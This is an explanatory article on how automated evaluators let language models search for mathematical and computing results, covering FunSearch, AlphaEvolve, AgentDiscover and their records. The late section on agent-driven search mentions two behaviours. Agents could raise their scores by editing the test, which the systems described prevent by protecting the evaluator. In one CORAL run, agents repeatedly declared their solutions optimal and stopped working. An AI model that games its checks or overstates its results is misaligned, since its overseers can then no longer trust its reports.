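# Automated evaluators and AI discovery: turning open-ended research into well-structured search

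## What is an automated evaluator, and when is a problem well structured?

An automated evaluator is a program that takes a proposed solution and returns a score or verdict without human judgement. Programmers have long written such programs to test software. Around 2023, researchers began using them for discovery by pairing them with large language models. The model proposes thousands of candidates, the evaluator scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, work this way and have produced new results in mathematics and computing. The method requires a question whose answers a program can score. Much of research has not been put in that form, so some researchers expect AI to advance fastest where machines can check the answers.

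### Finding and checking

The obvious way to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051 is to divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. This succeeds on the twenty-third attempt, at 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap between finding and checking widens quickly as the numbers grow. With six hundred digits, a laptop can still do the multiplication instantly, but trial division would not finish in the lifetime of the sun. Faster methods exist, but no published method is fast enough on an ordinary computer, and RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on this difficulty.

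Factoring has been hard in practice, but nobody has proved that it must be. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that AI labs had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that no AI company has publicly announced a way to crack RSA.

Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. It contains the yes-or-no questions where every "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 89?" belongs to NP, because 83 is the evidence. Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check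 a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, which is trivial. Fortnow writes that nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group.

The P versus NP question is whether every NP problem can also be solved quickly, and it is still open. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue of the statement that P and NP differ. After those proofs, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%.

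### Simon's criteria

A quick check is only one of the things that make a problem suitable for a machine. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, set out six. Simon, one of the founders of AI research, thought a formal definition impossible and offered these as characteristics that a problem may have to a greater or lesser extent:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it. For 8051, multiply and compare.
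2. There is a problem space, meaning a way to write down the starting point, the goal and every state the solver might reach or consider in between. For 8051, a state is the list of divisors tried so far.
3. The space also represents the moves from one state to another, including moves that a solver might consider and then find to be illegal. Here the move is to try the next number.
4. Whatever the solver can learn about the problem fits into such a space too. The discovery that 3 does not divide 8051, for instance, rules out every multiple of 3.
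5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the moves and their effects on paper match the laws of nature with complete accuracy. Arithmetic has no outside world, so 8051 passes for free.
6. All of this takes only practicable amounts of computation, and the solver can get at the information it needs with a practicable amount of search.

The sixth criterion applies to each basic step, such as one test or one move, and not to the number of steps the whole search takes. A well-structured problem can therefore still be hard. Factoring a six-hundred-digit number meets the criteria about as well as factoring 8051 does, but it may be infeasible.

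Even problems that seem well structured tend to fail the fourth criterion. Simon's extreme example of a well-structured problem was finding a proof in formal logic, where a mechanical proof checker can test any proposed proof. But a good prover may reason about the logic from outside it or borrow the structure of another proof, and the space of formulas that defined the problem can't represent either approach. Similarly, someone factoring 8051 may notice that it equals 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², rewrite it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and skip the search. Simon thought that ingenuity generally requires leaving the original space in this way.

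Designing a house is closer to the ill-structured end. The architect starts without a definite test for a good house. Nobody can list all the possible structures and materials. Simon's attempt includes geodesic domes, ice and camel's hides, but the architect's next idea may fall outside any such list. Drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly; Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked. Some important information also turns up late in the work, almost by chance.

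In Simon's account, architects still manage to finish houses by splitting the problem into smaller ones. For the heating system, experience and handbooks supply requirements, such as keeping the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is −5 outside and the walls lose heat at a known rate. A program could check whether a design meets them. The whole problem is then well structured "in the small" but ill structured "in the large". Because the smaller problems interact, a later decision can violate a requirement that an earlier one had met. The tests will also miss any requirement that nobody thought of.

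For Simon, then, structure was a matter of degree, and it depended on the solver as well as the problem, because a faster machine makes more computation practicable. He wrote that it is hardly an exaggeration to say there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalized. He granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards, but he did not think the solving was a formality. If it were, a person who faced a series of similar tasks would find only the first of them a problem, since its structure would carry over to the rest. In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed (2016) returned to the question after forty years of further research and agreed with Simon that the same principles of problem solving apply along the whole scale, though they apply differently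 as structure weakens.

### What makes an evaluator useful

An automated evaluator is Simon's first criterion written as code. For 8051 it takes two lines:

```
def evaluate(a, b):
    return a > 1 and b > 1 and a * b == 8051
```

Evaluators in research do the same job but are longer. In AlphaEvolve, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user writes a function that the system calls for every candidate but cannot modify. *AlphaResearch* (2025) presents a similar system whose evaluator has two modules, one that verifies that a candidate obeys the problem's constraints and one that measures how well it performs.

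*Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) gives a complete example. The task is to find an algorithm that divides a map into regions where different statistical relationships hold. The evaluator runs each candidate algorithm on simulated data, with a limit of 100 seconds, and returns five measures. The Rand Index, which is the share of pairs of places that two ways of dividing the map treat alike (both together or both apart), is the only one that guides the search. The evaluator logs the other four, including running time, but the search does not use them. This is deliberate, because a measure that the search has not been optimizing gives a more independent view of whether the algorithm has improved.

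The speed and cost of evaluation limit how many candidates a search can test. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) requires that running and scoring a candidate finish within a bounded time, such as minutes or hours. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that, with a fixed time limit per candidate, the total computing time for evaluation rises in proportion to the number of calls to the language model. If the limit is 100 seconds, evaluating ten thousand candidates takes up to a million seconds, or about twelve days on one machine. Using more machines shortens the wait but doesn't lower the total cost. If each evaluation were a week-long experiment at a single laboratory bench, ten thousand candidates would take about 192 years.

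Some evaluators are also noisy, giving the same candidate a different score each time because they draw random test data or time a program on a busy computer. Noise does more harm in a search than in ordinary measurement because a search keeps the highest scores, which are partly luck. If a thousand candidates are equally good and the noise follows a bell curve, the top score will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the true value, and the search will keep that candidate as an improvement even though it is no better than the others. Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise but slows the search, since halving the noise takes four runs per candidate.

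It also matters whether the evaluator returns a graded score or only pass or fail. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) distinguishes an evaluator of programs, which gives higher values to better programs, from a proof checker, which accepts or rejects. The two-line test for 8051 is pass or fail, so it gives a search no sign of which wrong guesses are closer to the answer. A graded score helps only when improving it leads the search towards the best solutions. Grading guesses by how far their product falls from 8051 would not do this, because 2 × 4025 misses by only 1 although neither number is a factor of 8051, while 83 × 96, which has one factor right, misses by 83.

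### Exact evaluators, proxies and judge models

Faithfulness matters more than all of this. An evaluator is faithful if a higher score brings more of what the user wants. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a report of mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve, states that the system optimizes whatever the scoring code measures. Evaluators fall into three kinds according to how the score relates to the goal.

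An exact evaluator directly measures the property researchers want. A standard example is the problem of placing 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The program checks that the circles fit and adds up the radii. *AlphaResearch* lists a human record of 2.634 from 2011 and a best result of 2.636 from its own system, which is indisputably better. The evaluator can confirm that a packing reaches 2.636, but showing that no packing does better requires a mathematical proof.

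A proxy evaluator returns a score that only tends to go with the desired property. Simon gave an early example from chess. The best move is well defined in principle, but no computer of the time could work it out, so chess programs chose the move that maximized an approximate evaluation of the position. That move could still be far from a winning one. The blow-up experiments are a modern example. A blow-up is an operation that geometers repeat to smooth out a singularity, a point where a shape has a crossing or a cusp. The mathematicians wanted a rule that assigns each stage a rank that always falls, because such a rule would show that the process must end. No program can test every singularity, so theirs simulated the process on a finite list. A rule that scores perfectly on the list may fail on a singularity outside it, and its score also depends on the penalties and tie-breakers the mathematicians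 chose. Simulators of physical systems are also proxies, because they match the laws of nature only approximately and so do not fully meet Simon's fifth criterion.

Where no mechanical test exists, developers sometimes use a judge model, a language model that grades the work. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, generates ideas for machine-learning research, runs the experiments, writes the manuscripts and reviews them, with no person involved. But the judge's standard comes from human writing and ratings, and nobody can read it directly as they can read the two lines for 8051. Li counts independence from the system that produced a result among the things that make evidence strong. A judge model is weak on this point when it resembles the model that wrote the work, because the two are likely to miss the same errors.

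### What the language model adds, and two uses for a score

An evaluator only scores candidates, so something else has to propose them. Older evolutionary programs changed their candidates more or less at random, and most random changes to a working program damage it. A language model trained on large amounts of code and scientific writing makes changes that often run and that draw on known techniques. Simon noted in 1973 that AI programs lacked a very large memory of potentially relevant information, and a language model provides something close to such a memory.

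An evaluator's score can be used in search or in training. A search uses the score to choose which candidates to keep, and the user ends up with a solution, while the language model can stay unchanged. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers train a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or code that must pass a set of tests. Each answer that passes earns a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make similar answers more likely. People then use the trained model on questions for which no evaluator exists. The terminology can be confusing because *AlphaResearch* also uses "verifiable reward" for a score that goes back into the model's prompts during a search.

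## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve turn an evaluator into a search?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both use the evaluator's score to choose which earlier programs go into the language model's next prompt. Over a run, the stock of examples available to the model improves. FunSearch, from December 2023, is the simpler system. Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which is easy to state and easy to solve by hand in its smallest interesting case.

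### The cap set problem

Each point in a 3 × 3 grid has two coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. The 12 lines are the rows, the columns, the two diagonals and wrapped lines such as (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 0), which leave the grid at one edge and come back at the opposite one. A cap set is a set of points that contains no complete line, and the problem is to find the largest.

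Any two points lie on exactly one line, whose third point brings the total in each coordinate to a multiple of 3. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), the third point is (2, 2). A program can therefore check a proposed set by computing the third point for every pair and looking for it in the set. In *FunSearch*, a talk on the system, Romera-Paredes (2024) uses the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). The third points for their six pairs are (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) again. None of these is in the set, so the set passes. They include all five points outside the set, so adding any other point would complete a line.

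No choice does better than four points. Suppose five points worked. Each row holds at most two of them, so one row holds exactly one point, P. Besides that row, three lines run through P, and together they cover the other two rows, where the remaining four points lie. Two of those four must therefore lie on the same line through P, which makes that line complete.

The same definition works with more coordinates. Four coordinates give the 81 cards of the game Set, where the largest layout without a winning triple has 20 cards. Mathematicians know the exact maximum up to dimension 6, where it is 112 points out of 729. In dimension 8 there are 6,561 points and about 7.2 million lines. The largest known set in that dimension had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

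Checking that set means testing 130,816 pairs, which takes a laptop about a second. The check doesn't show whether a set of 513 exists. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of combinations at roughly 10⁷⁶⁰, far too many to find the set by trying each one. The paper presents a version of FunSearch for working mathematicians. Jordan Ellenberg, who helped prove the main upper bound on cap sets, also worked on the original FunSearch.

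### The FunSearch loop

A user of FunSearch writes most of the program by hand and leaves one short function for the language model. For cap sets, in simplified form, the program looks like this:

```
def priority(point):              # the model rewrites this part
    return 0.0

def solve(n):                     # fixed
    chosen = []
    for p in sorted(all_points(n), key=priority, reverse=True):
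        if not completes_a_line(p, chosen):
            chosen.append(p)
    return chosen

def evaluate(n):                  # fixed
    return len(solve(n))
```

The fixed part, the skeleton, sorts the points from highest to lowest priority and adds each in turn unless it would complete a line. In the talk *FunSearch*, Omar Fawzi (2026), another of the system's developers, gives two reasons for this arrangement. The model doesn't have to write boilerplate, and the result is always a cap set. Even a poor priority function produces a valid set, though a small one.

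The starting function above gives every point the same priority, so the loop takes the points in counting order. On the 3 × 3 grid it adds (0, 0) and (0, 1), skips (0, 2), then adds (1, 0) and (1, 1), after which every remaining point completes a line. That scores 4, as would any other order. Order starts to matter in three dimensions, where counting order gives 8 points and the maximum is 9. In eight dimensions, counting order gives 256 points, the ones with no 2 among their coordinates. The loop can reach 512 only if the priority function puts the points in a different order.

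From that start, FunSearch repeats five steps:

1. Pick one of several separate populations of programs, called islands.
2. Draw two programs from that island at random, favouring high scores. According to *QUBE* (2024), which builds on FunSearch, the chance of a draw is proportional to the exponential of the score, so each extra point multiplies it by the same factor. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) adds that a program's length counts as well.
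3. Build the prompt. The lower-scoring program appears as `priority_v0` and the higher-scoring one as `priority_v1`. After them comes the bare heading of `priority_v2`, with a note describing it as an improved version.
4. Have the language model write the body of `priority_v2`.
5. Run the skeleton with the new function in place. If the program fails to run, discard it. Otherwise store it, with its score, on the island that its two parents came from.

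Romera-Paredes explains why the loop is needed by picturing all possible functions on a map where height represents score. Sampling many rewrites of the trivial starting function is very unlikely to produce one at the peak, but a chain of rewrites, each starting from a function that already scored well, can climb there gradually.

Favouring high scorers can let the descendants of one early leader fill the whole population, so that the search stalls on variations of a mediocre idea. To reduce this risk, FunSearch divides the population into islands that evolve separately. At intervals it ranks the islands by their best program, wipes the worse half and restarts each wiped island with a program from one of the survivors. In the benchmark runs of Ellenberg and colleagues, this happened every 15 minutes. A longer interval allows more time to improve an unusual idea, but also wastes more computing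 time on unpromising islands.

Romera-Paredes describes the original system as 15 copies of a language model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, feeding hundreds of evaluators, with a central database of programs between them. Cheap attempts at the same problem fall well short. Ellenberg and colleagues ran seven newer models on dimension 8 eight times each, at 50 cents to $20 a run, and no run got past 448 points.

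The choice of skeleton strongly affects the results, sometimes in ways that are hard to predict. Ellenberg's team also looked for large sets of grid points in which no three form an isosceles triangle. They tried two skeletons for the same problem: one started with an empty grid and added points in order of priority, and the other started with a full grid and removed them. With the second skeleton, the evolved functions did worse on average than removing points at random. A skeleton that built only mirror-symmetric sets reached 96 points on a 64 × 64 grid, compared with 86 for the plain one, which needed more computing to catch up.

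Ranking every point in advance gave better results than letting the function look at the points already chosen before naming the next. The team admits that ranking in advance is strange. A chess program that ranked all possible moves before the game and then always played the highest legal one would be terrible.

### Why look for a program instead of a set?

Listing the set of 512 points takes 4,096 digits. Changing a few digits usually puts three points on a line, which makes the set invalid, and such a change contains no idea that could be useful elsewhere. A priority function of ten or twenty lines of code describes the whole set. Changing one line of code can rearrange hundreds of points, and the skeleton keeps the result valid. The function also doesn't get longer as the dimension rises, while the list more than doubles with each extra coordinate.

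Searching through short programs works only if good solutions have short descriptions. The length of the shortest program that outputs an object is called its Kolmogorov complexity. A very short program can output a thousand alternating 0s and 1s, but a list of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. Romera-Paredes hypothesizes that most problems people care about are structured, so their solutions have low Kolmogorov complexity. The cap set result fits this hypothesis, but the method would work less well on a problem whose best solutions are irregular.

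The language model also biases the search towards code like that in its training data. Ellenberg and colleagues report that FunSearch usually produces a correct test for prime numbers in the first generation. It has much more trouble producing a test for numbers five less than a prime, though this task is formally no harder.

Another advantage of a program is that people can read it. In *FunSearch*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) describe noticing symmetries in the code of some high-scoring functions. One function treated coordinates i, i + 4 and i + 8 as a group. The researchers were working on a related problem, whose solutions yield cap sets in arbitrarily high dimensions. When they restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, they got better ones, which raised the rate at which cap sets are known to grow from 2.2180ⁿ to 2.2202ⁿ. Later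 work, some of it with other language models, has raised the rate again.

### From one function to a whole file

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) keeps FunSearch's basic loop but loosens almost every restriction on it. The user still supplies a function called `evaluate`, but it now returns a dictionary of scores, all of which the system tries to maximize. The user also supplies a working program and puts comment lines around the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, while the rest of the code stays fixed. A file can contain several blocks, and the first version can be as crude as functions that return a constant.

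Each round begins with a parent program and a few others from the database that serve as inspiration. The prompt includes these programs with their scores and output, and may also include equations, written advice or whole papers. The user can have the system vary the prompt's wording at random. The language model can also propose instructions for later prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these instructions in a separate database.

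The model replies with a diff, a list of edits that each give a passage in the parent program and its replacement. For a program hundreds of lines long, this requires less text than rewriting the whole program and leaves working code unchanged. For very short code, or when a complete rewrite is needed, the user can ask for the full text instead. The suggestions come from two models, which in 2025 were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash was fast and supplied most of the suggestions, while Pro was slower and supplied occasional better ones.

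AlphaEvolve then runs and scores the edited program, usually through an evaluation cascade. The user orders the tests from easiest to hardest, and a candidate moves to the next stage only if it does well enough in the earlier ones. For example, ten thousand 100-second evaluations take about twelve days on one machine. Adding a one-second first stage that passes one candidate in ten cuts this to about 31 hours. But the cascade rejects programs that do badly on small cases, even if they would do well on large ones.

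The search for faster ways to multiply matrices shows how an evaluator builds its scores. The evolved program is itself a numerical search for multiplication methods, and a method is better if it needs fewer multiplications of single numbers. The evaluator runs the program from many random starting points and returns the lowest count reached and the fraction of starts that reached it. The count alone would rarely change, since it moves in whole steps and each step is hard. The fraction lets AlphaEvolve favor a program that reaches 49 multiplications in half its attempts over one that does so once in a hundred. The evaluator also rounds every entry of a method to the nearest whole or half number, so that a success is exact rather than approximate. For 4 × 4 matrices with complex entries, the search got down to 48 multiplications through 15 successive edits.

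Novikov's team often saw the main score improve when AlphaEvolve optimized other scores too, so extra scores can help even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend to be built differently, which gives the prompts more varied examples. For qualities that are hard to write as code, such as a program's simplicity, the user can have a language model do the grading. AlphaEvolve then adds that grade to the other scores or uses it to discard candidates. This grading has the weaknesses of judge models, though AlphaEvolve still uses the mechanical scores as well.

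AlphaEvolve has to keep improving its best programs without losing variety, so its program database draws on FunSearch's islands and on MAP-Elites, an older method that sorts candidates into categories and keeps the best in each. An unusual program can therefore stay in the database even if it scores well below the best one.

AlphaEvolve also gives users more choice about what a candidate is. It can be the solution itself, a function that constructs the solution, as in FunSearch, or a program that searches for one. DeepMind used search programs for many of the mathematical problems. Each new program received the best construction so far and a fixed time to improve it, such as 1,000 seconds. The final construction often came from a series of programs, where early ones made large gains from a random start and later ones made fine adjustments. Novikov's team think constructor functions suit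 symmetric problems and search programs suit the rest. Using a series of search programs loses some of FunSearch's legibility, because there may be no single short program that describes the final construction.

The white paper compares the two systems directly:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code evolved | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
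| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Evaluation of one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
| Effect of a stronger language model | None seen | Better results |
| Content of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, scores, instructions, literature |
| Scores optimized | One | One or several |

The second and third rows depend on each other. Testing a million candidates at FunSearch's limit of 20 minutes each would take 38 years of processor time. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing on each candidate, so testing a thousand would take about 11 years of computing. Because AlphaEvolve's language model needs fewer attempts, the test for each one can be slower and more demanding, such as training a machine-learning model and measuring how well it does.

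### How the parts fit Simon's criteria

The `evaluate` function supplies the test that Simon asked for. The problem space is the set of programs that could fill the open function or blocks, and the user's first program is the starting state. The model's edits are the moves, and an edit is illegal if the resulting program fails to run. Limits on evaluation time keep each step practicable.

FunSearch matches Simon's description less closely when it comes to the goal. Simon's space contains a goal state that the solver can recognize when it gets there. FunSearch has no such state when it searches for cap sets in dimension 8, because nobody knows the size of the largest one. It has only higher and lower scores, and a run ends when the user stops it.

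Program search does better than most methods on Simon's fourth criterion, a space that can represent whatever the solver learns. A programming language can express a symmetry, a known algorithm or a new method of search. But FunSearch's database holds only programs and scores, so it doesn't record why an approach failed. When the symmetry turned up in the evolved code, people had to recognize it and narrow the search, a step outside the space FunSearch was searching.

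The method is limited to problems whose solutions can be evaluated without experiments in the outside world. A program can check a cap set, or run another program and time it, but it can't carry out a chemical reaction or a clinical trial. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that reliance on an automated evaluator "puts tasks that require manual experimentation out of our scope". They therefore chose problems from mathematics, computer science and the tuning of Google's computing systems.

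### Handing the search to an agent

In both systems, people decide before the run how programs will be chosen for each prompt. By 2026 there was reason to doubt that this selection method needed so much design. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports spending $28 to break ten records on Packomania, a website that tracks the best known packings. Its system is a single script that keeps only the current best program and calls a language model once per round, with no islands or program database.

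In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) instead let the language model choose the search strategy. They argue that no single strategy is best for every problem, or even for the whole of one run, and that a model that has read about classical search methods can choose among them during the run. If the model doesn't choose the strategy, using a better model improves the candidates but leaves the search unchanged.

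AgentDiscover puts a coding agent, a language model that can write and run code with tools, in a closed workspace. A separate server holds the evaluator and a database of every idea, candidate and lesson so far, with links showing which candidates came from which. The agent searches the database, runs experiments and submits a candidate. The server scores it and returns the result and the number of submissions left. When the agent stalls, or when rereading its growing record would use more resources than starting fresh, it writes down a lesson and stops. A new session then begins with an empty context, the same database and any tools the agent wrote in earlier sessions.

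An agent can use queries to apply the selection rules of older systems. For example, requesting the best candidate under each idea applies the MAP-Elites rule. Farahbakhsh's team collected more than 2,500 of the agents' queries, and the most common one listed each idea with the number of times it had been tried and its best score. An agent can sort this list to find either neglected ideas or the most successful ones. Some queries don't correspond to any fixed rule. On one network-routing task, the leading candidates all relied on the same family of methods, and an agent asked how good the best candidate outside that family was. In another run, an agent searched past lessons for methods that several sessions had recommended but none had tried.

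The goal of one Anthropic task is to write the fastest possible program for a simulated processor. With $100 of model use, AgentDiscover produced a program that ran in 960 cycles. EvoX, the best of four rival systems, reached 1,098 with the same model and budget. AgentDiscover also led in a second run, 1,010 to 1,139, though two runs are few. Fresh starts seem to matter. When a search had gone more than five candidates without progress, clearing the agent's context raised both the chance and size of an improvement. Ellenberg and colleagues had found something similar with FunSearch, where eight short runs beat one long run that cost six times as much. They suspected that the model relied too heavily on its own earlier choices.

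Researchers disagree about how much freedom the agent should have. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of CORAL, another system that leaves the search to agents. The run used a billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but its last improvement came after 231 million. After repeatedly declaring their solutions optimal, the agents used no tools in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions. In Zhang's design, no agent keeps a conversation from one call to the next. Ordinary software stores the results and prepares a summary for an Advisor, which assigns a specific experiment to each of several Workers. The Workers cannot see one another's files or the full history. This system also beat CORAL and EvoX on every task in its evaluation. Neither team tested against the other's system, and their results on the Anthropic task come from different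 models and budgets, so the results don't show which design is better.

Both designs protect the evaluator, because an agent that can write files and run commands could otherwise raise its score by editing the test. AgentDiscover scores candidates on a server that the agent cannot alter, and Zhang and colleagues run protected scoring code outside the Workers' environments. A protected evaluator can still be flawed. Farahbakhsh and colleagues had to correct several evaluators from earlier work that gave high scores to programs that had not solved the problem.

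## What have these systems found, and which part did the work?

Program search has set dozens of records since 2023, most of them by small margins. Studies that examine the systems' components attribute much of their success to the language model, the evaluator and the people who set up the problem. The evolutionary method of choosing which programs to build on seems to matter less than the early papers implied.

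### Mathematical constructions

In 2025 Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on the rest. For many of the matches, the known construction may already be optimal. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems that led to new results and advised on how to formulate them.

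| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing small hexagons into a large one (side of the large one) | 4.000 | 3.942 | 1.45% |
| Sums and differences of finite sets | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.2% |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8% |
| First autocorrelation inequality | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 0.3% |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 0.17% |
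| 26 circles in a square (sum of radii) | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 0.07% |
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.06% |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.0005% |

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In two dimensions it is 6, which you can check with coins. Erdős's problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs too often. AlphaEvolve's improvement on this problem is in the sixth decimal place. Each result is a record, but counting records gives the last row as much weight as the first.

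In November 2025, Gómez-Serrano and Tao published a larger study with Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* covers 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again reached the best known result on most of them and improved on several. The four mathematicians think experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with older methods. They were impressed by the range of problems, since setting one up took at most a few hours on average.

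Their most interesting results came from asking for a program that works at every size and scoring it on a range of sizes. This can reveal a new pattern, which can be more useful to a mathematician than a small numerical improvement. In the finite field Kakeya problem, for example, the goal is to find a small set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a space where the coordinates wrap around. AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size, and a third system, AlphaProof, wrote the proof in Lean. AlphaEvolve's constructions for two related problems each led Tao to write a paper.

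AlphaEvolve did best when the score was smooth, so that a slightly better construction received a slightly better score. When the score wasn't smooth, AlphaEvolve sometimes failed to find constructions that mathematicians already knew.

### Multiplying matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The school method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, one more than AlphaEvolve's method.

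That saves only 2%, but the method still works when the entries are themselves matrices, so the saving compounds. Multiplying two matrices with n = 4ᵏ rows and columns takes 48ᵏ multiplications of individual entries. That is n to the power of log₄ 48, and this exponent is about 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method. At n = 4,096, where k is 6, the new method uses about 12% fewer multiplications. It also needs additions, 256 per step in one later version. Adding two large blocks takes much less computation than multiplying them, so methods of this kind are worth using only on large matrices.

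Novikov's team called this the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years for this case, but earlier results qualify that claim. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, as the white paper notes, but they don't work when the entries are matrices, so they can't be used recursively. An earlier DeepMind system had also found a method with 47 for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. More seriously, Igor Kaporin announced a similar result in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve, using a conventional numerical method. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, mention Kaporin's announcement in a footnote.

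AlphaEvolve's method also had a practical drawback. Its coefficients are complex numbers, and a computer needs at least three ordinary multiplications for each complex one, which cancels the saving on ordinary matrices. Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers a month later. They used the fact that AB equals (AV)(V⁻¹B) for any invertible matrix V. Inserting such matrices changes a method's coefficients without changing its number of multiplications, and they found a choice that makes every coefficient a fraction. They later reported that Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) had shown, in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, that no such rewriting exists for Kaporin's method.

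*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) keeps the number of multiplications at 48 but reduces rounding errors. Its error bound grows as n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 in the 2025 version. AlphaEvolve was probably not the first to reach 48, but its method led to one that works on ordinary numbers.

AlphaEvolve lowered the record for 13 other matrix formats by one to three multiplications each. It only tied the records for 3 × 3 matrices (23 multiplications) and 5 × 5 matrices (93).

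Theorists also study how low the exponent can go for very large matrices. They have methods far better than Strassen's, but these are faster only for matrices too large for any computer to handle. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues) lowered the best proven bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Most improvements of the past 40 years have been about this size.

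The evaluator in this case rests on a 2025 theorem that turns any valid solution of a certain optimization problem into a proven bound on the exponent. Dupont and colleagues first reorganized the calculation to run in parallel, which let them solve a version with about 7 million adjustable numbers, up from about 25,000 in the previous record. They also wrote a new optimizer using techniques from machine learning. These steps lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then rewrote the optimizer, testing each candidate with a five-hour run on one graphics chip, and the total improvement rose to 0.000162. About 40% of the gain therefore came after AlphaEvolve was introduced, starting from an optimizer that people had already made very good. Dupont's team expects that much larger gains will need new mathematical ideas.

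### Savings in computing systems

Jobs in Google's data centres need both processors and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no further job can use those processors. AlphaEvolve looked for a rule to rank the machines that could take a given job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule it found gives the machine this score:

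−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

The scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so machines that the job would fill evenly tend to score higher. A machine scores −2.4 if the job would take 20% of its processors and 20% of its memory, but −5.8 if the job would take 50% of its processors and 10% of its memory.

The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads, so it was a proxy for live performance. Novikov and colleagues checked the rule on more recent workloads that the search had not seen before Google deployed it across all its data centres. Measurements there matched the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

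AlphaEvolve also worked on a kernel, a low-level routine, that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The kernel splits each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. The score was running time on real chips, and AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tile sizes that made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days instead of the months engineers had usually needed.

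Two further results differ widely in practical value. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for attention, a central calculation in language models, by 32%. It also found unnecessary bits to remove from a circuit for Google's AI chips, but other design tools later found the same waste independently.

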